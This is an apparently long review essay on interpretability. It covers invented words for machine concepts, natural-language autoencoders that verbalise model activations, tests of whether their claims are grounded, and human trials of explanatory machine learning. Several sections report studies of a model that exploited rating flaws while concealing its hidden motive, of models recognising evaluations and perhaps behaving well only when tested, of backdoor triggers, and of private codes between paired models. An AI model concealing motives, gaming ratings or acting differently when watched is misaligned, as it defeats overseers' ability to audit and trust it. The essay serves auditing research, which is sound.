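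Models sometimes describe a new word with words of their own invention. Park and colleagues trained a new word on answers suitable for young schoolchildren. When asked about the word, the model occasionally produced terms such as "poornessily", which it explained as making things simple and easy to understand. They suspect that these terms were failed attempts to write the new word, because the model had seen it only in questions during training. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) have since trained models to produce a new word as well as respond to it, for example by naming the behavior in a transcript.

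### Will larger models come to share human concepts?

In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues answer several objections, including that new words will become unnecessary as models grow. A few years ago language models could barely write a coherent paragraph, and now they write poems, code and emails. If this is because models share more concepts with people than they used to, larger models trained on more data may eventually close the gap between their concepts and ours.

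Hewitt and colleagues reply that some differences are likely to persist. For example, a meaningless change to one word in a prompt can drastically alter a model's response. They add that the gap may have narrowed while machines were approaching human performance, but will probably widen once machines surpass it, because machines will then do things people do not yet know how to do.

Neither side's main argument is conclusive. Better performance is weak evidence of shared concepts, because a model can write a good poem without dividing up the world as a poet does. Superhuman performance is also weak evidence of foreign concepts. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person, but the concept of multiplication is the same. Particular cases are better evidence for foreign concepts. One is the ideas that researchers extracted from the chess program AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters.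 Another is "lack", which suggests that two models may come to agree with each other without agreeing with people. But Google built both Gemini and Gemma, so the similarity may come from how the company trains its models.

Researchers could settle the question one concept at a time by testing whether larger models align better than smaller ones with the same group of people. Even if they do, someone would still have to check each label on each new model, because an average improvement does not show that a particular word fits.

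### Are long descriptions enough?

Another objection is that existing words can already describe any concept, even if the description is long. People often extend their knowledge by combining words they have, and a concept that nobody can describe is arguably one that nobody can understand. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a description may be possible for any concept, but think it could be too long to use. Someone without the word "house" would have to describe one every time, and could not combine the idea with others to make "houseboat" or "courthouse".

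Descriptions do well in the experiments. In the table above, the new words beat the long descriptions by an average of nine percentage points, but only because of one concept, the frequent use of "like". Without it, the descriptions average 92% and the new words 90%. On another model, Mistral 7B, Park and colleagues compared new words with the plain English instructions they had used to generate the training data. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and the instruction 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the instruction closed 85.7% and the new word 69.2%.

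All of these concepts already had ordinary English names, so they were easy to describe. The follow-up study by Hewitt and colleagues includes a harder case, a new word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a given reference answer. Nobody knows what else such answers have in common. The new word produced them 67% of the time, compared with 28% for a prompt containing five examples. For short answers, however, the examples succeeded 92% of the time and the new word 74%. This is the best evidence that new words help when people have no word for a concept, but it comes from one concept, and the new word was compared with five examples rather than a long description.

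The concept is also easy to define completely, as "answers that Gemini considers more probable", but a person who has read that definition still cannot pick out such answers. The definition is readable but not comprehensible, like the logic program that defined "grandparent" with p and p1.

The argument about combining words has mixed support. Hewitt and colleagues report that their new words combined quite well with each other and with negation. When Park and colleagues put their two words into one prompt, the answers stayed short, closing 84.5% of the gap, but were hardly more suitable for children than the model's normal answers, at 23.4%.

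Both replies to the objection concern convenience and apply most clearly to the machine, which learns the word through training. Researchers can't adjust an embedding in a person, so a new word is as private to her as p1 until she has studied enough descriptions or examples to apply it herself. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it, and they expect people to learn only the machine concepts just beyond what they already know.

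## Describing a neural network's internal states in ordinary language

A new word can refer to a machine concept, but people need a description of the concept before they can use the word. Language models can now write such descriptions, even of the activations inside other models. A language model trained to do this is called a verbalizer. Older tools express an activation as a weighted sum of items from a fixed list, such as single words or numbered features, and a researcher then has to interpret the sum. English words can combine to describe almost anything, and most people who need the descriptions can already read English.

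A false description of a network's internal states reads as smoothly as a true one. Researchers therefore need to test a verbalizer's output, but they disagree about what the available tests measure.

### One neuron at a time

OpenAI researchers published the first automated method in 2023, which described single neurons in GPT-2, an early language model. A neuron is one unit of the network, and its activity is a single number for each word the network reads.

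1. A language model reads passages marked with the neuron's activity on each word, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. A second model receives the description and an unmarked passage, and predicts the neuron's activity on each word.
3. The match between the predicted and actual activity is the description's score.

A description's score is the correlation between the activity it predicts and the neuron's actual activity. This is a kind of fidelity, so it depends on which passages the researchers choose. Suppose a neuron responds only to the word "Paris", and the description is "French cities". In 1,000 words of news that name French cities ten times, nine of them Paris, the description makes one mistake and the correlation is 0.95. In a guide to the south of France of the same length, where only one of the ten names is Paris, the correlation falls to 0.31. The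 score cannot distinguish what a neuron does from something that merely tends to occur at the same time. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) reports that the OpenAI researchers gave this warning themselves.

A stricter test is to change the neuron's activity and check for the effect the description implies. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) cites a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues that tested neuron descriptions causally and found high error and little efficacy.

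A network's internal states may be hard to describe partly because neurons are the wrong unit to describe. Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons, so each neuron takes part in many features, and no short phrase fits it well. Researchers turned to directions in the whole activation, which are often easier to name, and then to verbalizers that describe an entire activation at once.

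### The loop in a natural language autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input after compressing it into a code. In a natural language autoencoder, the code is English text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic and applied it to the company's Claude models. The method uses a target model, which stays unchanged, and two modified copies of that model.

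1. The target model reads a text. The researchers take its activation at one word, from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network. They call this activation h (it has nothing to do with the reader's concept h in the distance formula) and scale it to length 1.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description. One position in the prompt holds h in place of a word's embedding. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages.
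3. The second copy, the reconstructor, consists only of the layers up to the one that produced h. It reads the description, without seeing h or the original text, and produces an estimate ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both copies to bring ĥ closer to h. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a better estimate.

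The training minimizes the squared distance between h and ĥ. For two lists of length 1,

‖h − ĥ‖² = 2 − 2 cos(h, ĥ)

so reducing the distance is the same as raising the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Dingeto states the goal in this second form.

A raw cosine can be misleading, because activations from one layer often point in broadly similar directions. Even an estimate of the wrong activation may get a high score. Dingeto therefore measures a floor, the average cosine between estimates and activations that do not belong together, and corrects for it:

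score = (cosine − floor) / (1 − floor)

The corrected score is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. For example, a cosine of 0.85 with a floor of 0.60 gives a corrected score of (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use another measure, the fraction of variance explained. It is 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average activation, and 1 for a perfect one. The same result can score much lower on this measure than on Dingeto's. If the floor equals the average cosine between two different activations, the example above has a squared error of 0.30 against a variance of 0.40, so it explains 25% of the variance. The autoencoders for three Claude models explained 60% to 80%.

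### Why the text stays in English

This goal doesn't require the text to mean anything to a person. In early experiments, some verbalizers began to produce garbled text while their reconstructions improved. The researchers prevented this in two ways. Before the main training, they trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, which had read snippets of text and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" where each snippet stopped. During the main training, they used a penalty to keep the verbalizer's style close to those summaries.

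The readable style therefore comes from imitation. The researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases. For example, if the summarizing model tends to describe texts by genre and tone, the verbalizer may do so too, whether or not the target model relies much on either.

The two copies could also develop a private code, in which words carry information unrelated to their usual meaning. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French before reconstructing the activation. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests they did not depend on particular phrasing or word order.

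### What the descriptions helped to find

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

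This is good evidence that the descriptions were useful, because the training examples existed independently of the autoencoder. The researchers also tested some descriptions by editing them. In one test, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and changed related words to match. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The model then stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and about half the time it ended the line with "mouse" or "house".

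A more ambitious use is to find out whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Such a model might behave well only because of the test, and it might not mention its suspicion. The researchers took descriptions at 50 random points in each response and flagged the response if any of them referred to an evaluation. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, reports that the descriptions indicated awareness in 16% of responses on a test of destructive coding, where the model never mentioned a suspicion, and on 26% of problems in a well-known programming benchmark. The rate was below 1% in conversations with real users.

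These percentages are useful only for comparing one situation with another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that a rate of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. With 50 descriptions per response, a false alarm rate of one description in 1,000 would flag almost 5% of responses. The method also misses cases. On a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, it flagged fewer responses than were flagged from the model's own text.

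The same researchers tried the method on a Claude model that others had trained to have a hidden motive. The model exploited 47 supposed flaws in the way AI systems receive ratings, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and concealed this. An automated auditor had to discover the motive behind this behavior without access to the training data. Anthropic reports that the auditor failed in most attempts, but succeeded more often with the autoencoder (12% to 15%) than with other tools (under 3%).

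### The developers' own warnings

The descriptions contain many false statements. One of the descriptions for the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, although the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were right more often than names, quotations and other details. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring words were also more likely to be true.

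The researchers tested whether the reconstructor could identify false claims. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the results varied so much that the test only weakly indicated whether any single claim was true. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes, treating them as hypotheses and checking them by other means.

Two other problems with these descriptions are harder to address. A verbalizer is a full language model, so it may draw conclusions that go beyond what the internal state h contains, and nobody can tell which part of h led to which sentence. A model may also be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behavior may be unable to name the trigger even when other tools can detect it.

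The computation required also limits the method. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, the method's main training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Describing one activation takes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the researchers consider it impractical to cover every token of a text much longer than 10,000 tokens.

### What a good round trip proves

A description passes the reconstruction test if it contains enough to rebuild h, and the test does not penalize false additions that leave ĥ unchanged. Dingeto's study, from July 2026, measured how often specific claims in a description affect the reconstruction. It used a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, on ordinary web text. The study changed each of 1,517 claims separately and reconstructed the activation after each change. For example, a treaty's date might be changed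 from 1648 to 1748. A claim counted as grounded if changing it lowered the corrected score by more than a set threshold.

The descriptions had a high average score of 0.84, but only 4.2% of their specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10.

Dingeto treats 2% as a lower bound because reconstruction is not very sensitive. In a control test, it detected a known topic in the activation only 28% of the time. If the main test missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5%, which is still small. An ungrounded claim may still be true, since a verbalizer that has the right topic can guess some details correctly, but the score provides no evidence for it.

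Most of the details seem to be missing from the activation itself. Dingeto fitted probes, simple formulas that predict one property directly from h. After correction for chance, the probes recovered specific facts about 6% of the time and the general subject about 18% of the time. Paraphrasing had little effect on the reconstruction score, but the score fell sharply when Dingeto hid the words that carried the content. A good reconstruction score therefore shows that a description has the right gist, which supports the developers' advice to read for themes.

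### Private codes

Dingeto found a different failure in an artificial setting. Small models read stories and marketplace scenes built from fixed templates, so Dingeto knew exactly what each text contained. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed a private code. In such a code, the verbalizer might write "mirror" whenever the story contains a lamp. The description is false, but a reconstructor that has learned the convention can still rebuild the activation from it.

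To confirm this, Dingeto gave the descriptions to a second reconstructor that had never seen the pair's output. The share of coded claims that made a difference fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims still helped the second reconstructor, so it was not simply worse.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of hidden codes in the Claude autoencoders, but their tests would probably miss a code like this one. A paraphrase can keep the word "mirror", and a French translation would use "miroir", so the false claim survives and the original reconstructor may still be able to use it. Giving the descriptions to an independent reconstructor would be a better test. Dingeto also found signs of the problem in Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text. About 48% of the words that its verbalizer's descriptions attributed to the text affected the reconstruction, but only 6% of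 the attributed words were in the text. These results are a reason to run the test on larger models, but they don't show that larger models have codes.

### Changing the model to make it easier to describe

Rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims did not solve the problem. It learned to rearrange its sentences in ways that raised the reward, but the separate check of individual claims showed no improvement. Dingeto therefore proposes changing the target model. The method, called RECAP, adds a second goal to the model's training:

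total loss = language loss + w × readout loss

The language loss measures how badly the model predicts text. The readout loss measures how badly a simple formula, called a probe, recovers chosen facts from the activation. The weight w sets the balance between the two losses. Training on both pushes the model to store those facts so that the probe can recover them.

In the artificial setting, new probes could then read all the chosen facts, new verbalizers expressed them almost perfectly, and no codes appeared. The model's predictions of text became about 0.1% less confident. The results were weaker for Pythia-160M. With RECAP, 44% of the words that the verbalizer reported as being in the text were actually there, compared with 6% without it, but the reconstruction still depended on many words that were not.

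A probe was more reliable than the verbalizer's descriptions. Given one true and one false claim from the verbalizer, a probe on the RECAP model ranked the true one higher 96.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% for a probe on a model without RECAP. Dingeto then replaced true words in the descriptions with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high. This removed about 87% of the drop in score that false words normally cause. The probe on the RECAP model still ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time, while the probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

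RECAP resembles Michalski's approach more than the surrogates do, because it shapes what the machine learns so that it can be reported, and it has similar limits. Someone has to choose in advance which facts should be readable, and the RECAP probe did no better than the ordinary one on words outside the chosen set. The method cannot help with a finished model that nobody can retrain. It also shows only what an activation stores, not whether the model uses it. In Dingeto's tests, altering the stored content hardly changed the model's behavior, so the model may have been storing the facts without using them.

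### Identifying a state without explaining it

Dingeto mainly checked claims about what a text contained. Model auditors usually want to know what the model is doing with the text, and Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction cannot test claims about this.

Their argument, from October 2026, divides a description into two parts. The first identifies the state, and the second characterizes it by stating what it does. Suppose a verbalizer writes that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor only needs enough information to identify which activation to rebuild, and the first part may be enough. If so, the second part could be false or missing without affecting the score. In the same way, "the red car by the gate, which belongs to the dentist" will lead someone to the right car even if it belongs to the baker.

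They contrast the reconstruction test with an experiment in which researchers asked an earlier Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers believed that the model first represented Texas and then used it to find the answer. When they replaced the internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This experiment could have shown that the model was not using the feature in this way, whereas the reconstruction test never changes a state to see what happens.

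The Anthropic paper offers a reply, because the researchers did change internal states. Besides the couplet, they used a prompt that asked for an odd number but included a line of code rewarding even ones. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The researchers edited the description to mention a penalty instead of a reward, and used the difference to alter the activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. They conclude that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. However, the result is fragile, and they report that it does not appear to replicate on the public version of the model.

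Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words changed the model's behavior, but argue that the edit may have acted like a new instruction in the prompt. In their view, the result shows that the state affects the choice of number, but not whether the state is a belief, a record of the instructions or a leaning toward certain answers. They make a similar argument about the Anthropic researchers' finding that signs of test awareness became less frequent, or at least no more frequent, when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. A state that depended only on how artificial a prompt looked would produce the same pattern, even if the model had no belief about being tested.

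Another reply is that the developers already tell people to check each description by other means. Šekrst and Geld agree that this advice is sound, but point out that such checks work best in the cases where people least need them. Researchers can look for faulty training data, as they did in the Russian case, but nobody can look up whether a model in ordinary use has a hidden motive.

The argument is right that a high score does not establish what a state does, but it is less clear how often this matters in practice. The developers' deletion experiment covered only claims about the input text, so it does not show whether claims about the model's purposes usually affect the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld suggest that an auditor could edit only the claim about purpose and reconstruct the activation from both versions. If the two results are the same, the score does not support the claim.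 If they differ, she can add the difference to the model's activation and check whether the model behaves as it should if the claim is true. Šekrst and Geld would print a claim in a separate field, marked as a hypothesis, until it passes such a check.

### Whose knowledge a verbalizer reports

A verbalizer also has knowledge of its own. Suppose it receives an activation from a sentence about the United States and names the dollar as the currency. The target model may have been representing the dollar, or the activation may have contained only "United States" and the verbalizer added the dollar from its own knowledge.

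*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) tested this on two older methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a copy of the model without further training, while LIT trains the copy to answer questions about activations. The researchers used six sets of questions from earlier evaluations, on topics such as currencies and athletes' sports. For comparison, they gave the same model the original text and the question, without the activation.

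| Target model | Patchscopes | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 64% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 27% | 61% | 68% |

On average, neither method did better than the comparison. A high score on these questions therefore does not show that a verbalizer extracted any information from the activation that was not already in the text.

To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people and trained a target model on their biographies, which the verbalizer never saw. When the details fitted stereotypes suggested by the names, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details among the people, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%, and its answers matched the original details better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned. In a third version, the details were fictional too, and both methods scored zero on every question.

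The verbalizers were evidently guessing from the names, but that does not fully explain why they failed to read the rest. The activations came from the first half of the network, where the model may not yet have recalled the facts. In a later experiment with fictional details, even a probe trained on the activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time, although each question had at most ten possible answers.

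The researchers also tested the reverse case, in which the verbalizer had information about the fictional people and the target model did not. LIT gave the "right" answer between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the question, though none of those answers could have come from the target. The lowest figure is close to chance, but the highest is well above it.

This study did not include natural language autoencoders, which avoid one of its problems because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target, so both begin with the same knowledge. But it can still be unclear whether a description comes from the target's internal states or from the verbalizer's own knowledge. In the audit described above, the hidden motive depended on a fictional Oxford study of flaws in rating systems. The verbalizer sometimes mentioned the Oxford study, although the autoencoder's training data did not include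 it. However, the verbalizer was a copy of a model that had learned about the study, so it might have supplied the name itself.

Whether a description draws on the activation or only on the verbalizer's own knowledge matters a great deal to an auditor who wants to know what the model was using at a particular moment. It hardly matters if she only wants to know what the model has learned, since the knowledge came from the model either way. One result suggests that the activation did contribute. When the researchers trained an autoencoder on a later layer, its descriptions no longer mentioned rating systems, although they still mentioned some of the model's odd habits. Earlier work had also found no features for rating systems at later layers. If the verbalizer had drawn only on its own knowledge, it is not obvious why changing the layer would have removed the mentions of rating systems.

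### Recovering the text first

One way to separate a verbalizer's guesses from what it reads in an activation is to split the job between two models. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, September 2026) describes such a method, called AVPO. The first model receives an activation and tries to reconstruct the text that produced it, without knowing what questions will be asked. A second model then answers questions using only the reconstructed text. If an answer is wrong, a researcher can read that text to see whether the information was already missing.

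Training the first model to copy texts word for word worked poorly because this training gave every word equal importance. So the researchers had the model write eight versions of each text and scored them. A version scored well if the second model could use it to answer one question about the gist and one about a detail, and if it preserved names and numbers. Further training made the better versions more likely and the worse ones less likely. Training only on the better versions helped very little.

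The texts were at most 64 tokens long and came from sources such as Wikipedia, news and scientific papers. The table shows the results for activations from Llama 3.1 8B. UAV was the best earlier method the researchers tested.

| Method | Gist | Detail | Outputs with heavy repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAV | 45.4% | 53.1% | not reported |
| AVPO with a smaller model, before preference training | 34.6% | 43.3% | 1.5% |
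| AVPO with a smaller model, after four rounds | 62.5% | 62.3% | 36.6% |
| AVPO with Llama itself, after four rounds | 59.3% | 62.4% | 28.4% |

The largest gains over UAV are 17.1 percentage points on gist and 9.3 on detail, though they come from different versions of AVPO. The same language model provided the training rewards and judged the final answers, so some of the improvement may reflect that model's preferences. The comparison also left out natural language autoencoders. More than a third of the best version's outputs were highly repetitive, which would make them tiresome for a person to read even if the second model could still extract the answers.

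The researchers also tried the method on one-sentence summaries of patients' notes, a kind of text it had not seen in training. Earlier methods invented a patient's name 87% to 99% of the time. AVPO invented one only 10% of the time because it usually gave no name at all, and it got the name right in only 3% of cases. A missing name is safer for readers than an invented one. But preference training for gist also reduced AVPO's accuracy in identifying the patient's sex from 96% to 70%, no better than answering without any information.

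AVPO makes it easier to see where an error arose, but its purpose is narrower than the autoencoder's. It is meant to recover what the model read. Li and colleagues would not count that as privileged knowledge, because an auditor usually has the text already. In the Russian case, a perfect copy of the user's English message would not have explained why the model replied in Russian.

### What a model can put into words

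All these methods assume that words can express what an activation contains. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study by Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, suggests that words may be able to express only part of it. The study looked for the representations that a model is ready to report. Anthropic's shorter account for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), introduces the idea with an example from the human brain. People can describe a plan to go shopping, but not how their brains adjust their posture.

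The researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the lens measures how an internal activation affects the model's eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts. This picks out concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not it goes on to mention them. Bownds reports that the researchers call this set of concepts the J-space and compare it to a global workspace. In global workspace theory, the brain makes a small set of representations available for report and deliberate reasoning, while most processing remains automatic and inaccessible.

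Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who work on global workspace theory, note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the set lies within a band of intermediate layers. Their commentary grew out of several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers while the study was still changing, partly in response to their questions. It is therefore an informed assessment but not an independent replication.

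If the finding holds, a model's reports about itself will tend to omit anything outside the set, even if the model has no tendency to deceive. Asking it more questions would not help much. The averaging may also exclude some concepts that matter, because a representation that strongly affects the output in one context out of 10,000 could have a tiny average effect. A hidden trigger for bad behavior might work this way.

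A representation outside the set may still be readable, however, because a probe reads numbers directly and does not depend on what the model can put into words. In Dingeto's artificial marketplace, probes could recover some facts from the model's internal states 55% to 72% of the time, while the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time. A trained verbalizer might also learn to describe representations that the original model could not report, since its training rewards anything that improves the reconstruction. Comparing an autoencoder's accuracy on concepts inside and outside the J-space would show whether it does. Without such a comparison, an auditor cannot conclude that a model lacks a motive because a description does not mention it.

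## Testing whether people learn the machine's concept

Finding out whether people learn the machine's concept from a text requires a trial with people. A fidelity score compares the text with a model, and a reconstruction score compares two lists of numbers, so neither measures what a reader learns. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* cites a complaint that many studies of explanations never measured how the explanations affected their intended users.

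The trials that grew out of Michie's criteria mostly follow the same plan.

1. The researchers divide people at random into two groups.
2. One group studies examples. The other studies the machine's explanation, often together with examples.
3. The researchers take the material away.
4. Both groups answer questions about new cases.

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021), in *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning*, call the difference between the groups' mean scores the explanatory effect:

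E_ex(D, H, M(E)) = C_ex(D, H, M(E)) − C(D, H, E)

D is the correct definition of the concept, H is the population of people, E is the set of examples, and M(E) is what the machine learned from those examples. C is the mean score of people who studied only the examples, and C_ex is the mean score of people who studied the machine's explanation. The explanation was beneficial if C_ex is higher than C and harmful if it is lower.

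Suppose five people study the laundry rule and then sort ten new garments each, getting 8, 7, 9, 6 and 5 right, a mean of 7. Five others study labeled garments instead and get 6, 7, 5, 6 and 6 right, a mean of 6. The explanatory effect is 7 − 6 = 1 garment in ten, or 10 percentage points. But one person who read the rule did worse than the average person who didn't, and with groups this small the difference could easily be luck, so researchers add a statistical test.

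The formula scores people against the correct answers, not the machine's answers. In the logic program trials described below, the machine's rules were correct, so a reader who had learned its concept perfectly would have scored 100%.

### Do invented terms help readers?

A machine learner can shorten a program by inventing a term such as p1 for "parent", but the reader then has to work out what p1 means. Schmid, Zeller and colleagues (2017), in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, tested whether the shorter program is easier to understand. Their main sample was 78 cognitive science students at Osnabrück who had taken a course in Prolog, a logic programming language.

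Each student read four programs that defined "grandfather", "grandparent", "great-grandparent" and "ancestor", each under the name p. Some students saw the words "father" and "mother" in the definitions, while others saw q1 and q2. Two of each student's programs used p1 and two did not. The students answered seven questions about each program and suggested a name for p, either before or after the questions.

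Average scores were higher with familiar words on all four programs, but the difference was statistically significant only for "grandfather". The invented term did not help in general. It was most likely to help with "great-grandparent", the program it shortens most. The only sign of a benefit there came from students who saw q1 and q2 and answered the questions before naming the program, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

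Recognizing the concept made a clearer difference than the length of the program.

| Program | Students who named it correctly | Their mean score out of 7 | Mean score of students who named it wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 of 78 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 of 78 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 of 78 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 of 78 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Finding the name may not have caused the higher scores. Students who had to think of a name first did no better overall, so a correct name may just be a sign that someone has understood the program. Wrong names can also show how a student has misunderstood it. Some were too narrow, such as "grandson" or "grandfather" for "grandparent", and others were too broad, such as "related" for "ancestor". A student who thinks that p means "related" will wrongly say that it holds between cousins.

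The results also depended on who was reading. In a pilot study at Imperial College London, 13 of 16 computer science students with a strong background in logic answered every question correctly, with or without familiar words. About a third made notes, and some wrote "parent" or a similar name beside the symbols before answering, although nobody had asked them to.

Schmid and colleagues adopted a definition of comprehensibility that requires people to answer questions without seeing the program again. The trial was more lenient, because the students saw the program a second time with the first question. They therefore had to show only that they could apply a program in front of them, not that they had learned its concept.

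### The first demonstration of ultra-strong learning

Muggleton and colleagues tested Michie's ultra-strong criterion in 2018 by giving 43 students who knew Prolog a family tree disguised as a fictitious chemistry, in which "exothermic" stood for "grandparent". They disguised it because anyone can work out "grandparent" from a family tree, so a rule would give little extra help to people who study examples.

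One group of 22 students first saw positive and negative test results and tried to find the rule behind them. Thirteen wrote down a rule, but only one got it right, and the researchers left that student out of the scores. The group then answered seven questions, studied the rules learned by a program called Metagol, and answered seven more. The other 21 students did an unrelated task and received Metagol's rules immediately afterward.

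| Group | What they had studied | Mean score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| First group, first test | Examples only | 1.76 |
| First group, second test | Examples, then the rules | 5.24 |
| Second group, only test | The rules | 4.33 |

The fairest estimate of the explanatory effect is the difference between the two groups' scores on their first tests, which is 4.33 − 1.76 = 2.57 points, or 37 percentage points. The first group improved by more, 3.48 points, but some of that may have come from practice. To measure the effect of practice, the researchers would have needed a group that took the test twice without seeing the rules.

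The score of 1.76 is lower than the 3 points a student would average by guessing every time, since five of the questions had two substantive answers and two had four (5 × ½ + 2 × ¼ = 3). Students could also choose "don't know", and presumably many did before they had seen the rules, so some of the 2.57 points may reflect a greater willingness to answer. But the group that saw only the rules still scored 1.33 points more than a guesser would.

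Muggleton and colleagues concluded that some concepts are hard for people to discover from examples but easy to apply once someone states the rule. Their trial was the first documented success on Michie's ultra-strong criterion. The participants were students who could already read the language the rules were written in, and the task was one that people learned almost nothing about from examples alone.

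### When explanations make people worse

A game gives people more of a chance to learn on their own. Ai and colleagues began with noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). They tested explanations on undergraduates, schoolchildren and online workers, and found no consistent effect. They thought many adults already played too well to improve, while the amount of information overwhelmed the schoolchildren.

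The researchers then disguised this game as well. In their Island Game, the nine squares become territories spread over three islands, and each territory is marked with one or more resources. A player wins by holding all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. Few people notice that these combinations correspond exactly to the eight winning lines in noughts and crosses.

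A program called MIPlain learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. Its vocabulary included the "pair", a line where a player holds two places and the third is empty. To win in two moves, the player makes a move that leaves her with two pairs and her opponent with none. The opponent can block only one pair, so the player wins with the other. To win in three, she makes a single pair, the opponent blocks it, and she applies the two-move rule. The researchers turned these rules into short texts and pictures.

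The main comparison involved 58 online workers who had scored neither very high nor very low on a first test. All of them practiced on nine positions and saw the correct answers, and half also saw explanations. They then took a second test.

- In positions that could be won in one move, the explanations made no significant difference.
- In positions that took two moves, people who had seen explanations did significantly better (p = 0.028).
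- In positions that took three moves, the two groups started level, but the scores of people who saw explanations then fell (p = 0.005).

To explain this pattern, Ai and colleagues proposed a "cognitive window" with two bounds. It resembles Michie's human window, but each bound has a formula.

The first bound concerns learning the rules. Ai and colleagues assume that people learn by searching among possible programs, much as their software does. Suppose there are m templates for rules, p relation symbols and at most j conditions in a rule. If n is the largest number of rules that everyone in a population H can grasp, the bound for a program P is

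B(P, H) = mⁿ · pⁿ⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾

For each rule, the learner picks one of m templates and fills 1 + j places with one of p symbols. In the Island Game, m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, so there are 4 × 2³ = 32 possible rules and 32ⁿ possible programs of n rules. The researchers estimated from people's written descriptions of their strategies that the online workers could manage two rules and a group of students four. The bounds are then 32² = 1,024 programs and 32⁴, or about a million. Written out in full, the three-move strategy has seven rules, which gives about 34 billion possibilities. If S is the set of programs a learner would have to search, the theory predicts harm when

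|S| > B(M(E), H)

The second bound concerns the effort of applying the rules. Ai and colleagues count the symbols in every step that a program goes through to answer a question q:

Cog(P, q) = Σ C(t), summed over all steps t

Here C(t) is the number of symbols in step t. For example, a board with nine places costs 10, one for each place and one for the word "board". The comparison is with a program that solves the problem using as few basic concepts as possible, here only the legal moves and the definition of a win. If P₀ is that program, the theory predicts no benefit when

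Cog(M(E), q) ≥ Cog(P₀, q)

The explanation for winning in one move is to make the winning move, which saves no effort. The two-move rule saves effort because counting pairs is easier than imagining each of the opponent's replies.

The window fits all three results, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The researchers estimated n from the same experiment they used to test the first bound, so the data helped shape the prediction. They also tried the game on university students, but only nine had suitable starting scores, and just two of those received no explanations. A stronger test would set both bounds in advance and then use a new game and new players.

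Whether or not the formulas hold up, the three-move result shows that a correct explanation can do harm. MIPlain's rules were right, and the text followed them closely. Ai and colleagues think people learned only part of the strategy. They rated none of the participants' written descriptions of it as high quality. A player who remembers half of a plan may do worse than one who relies on her own judgment.

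### Teaching a long program in parts

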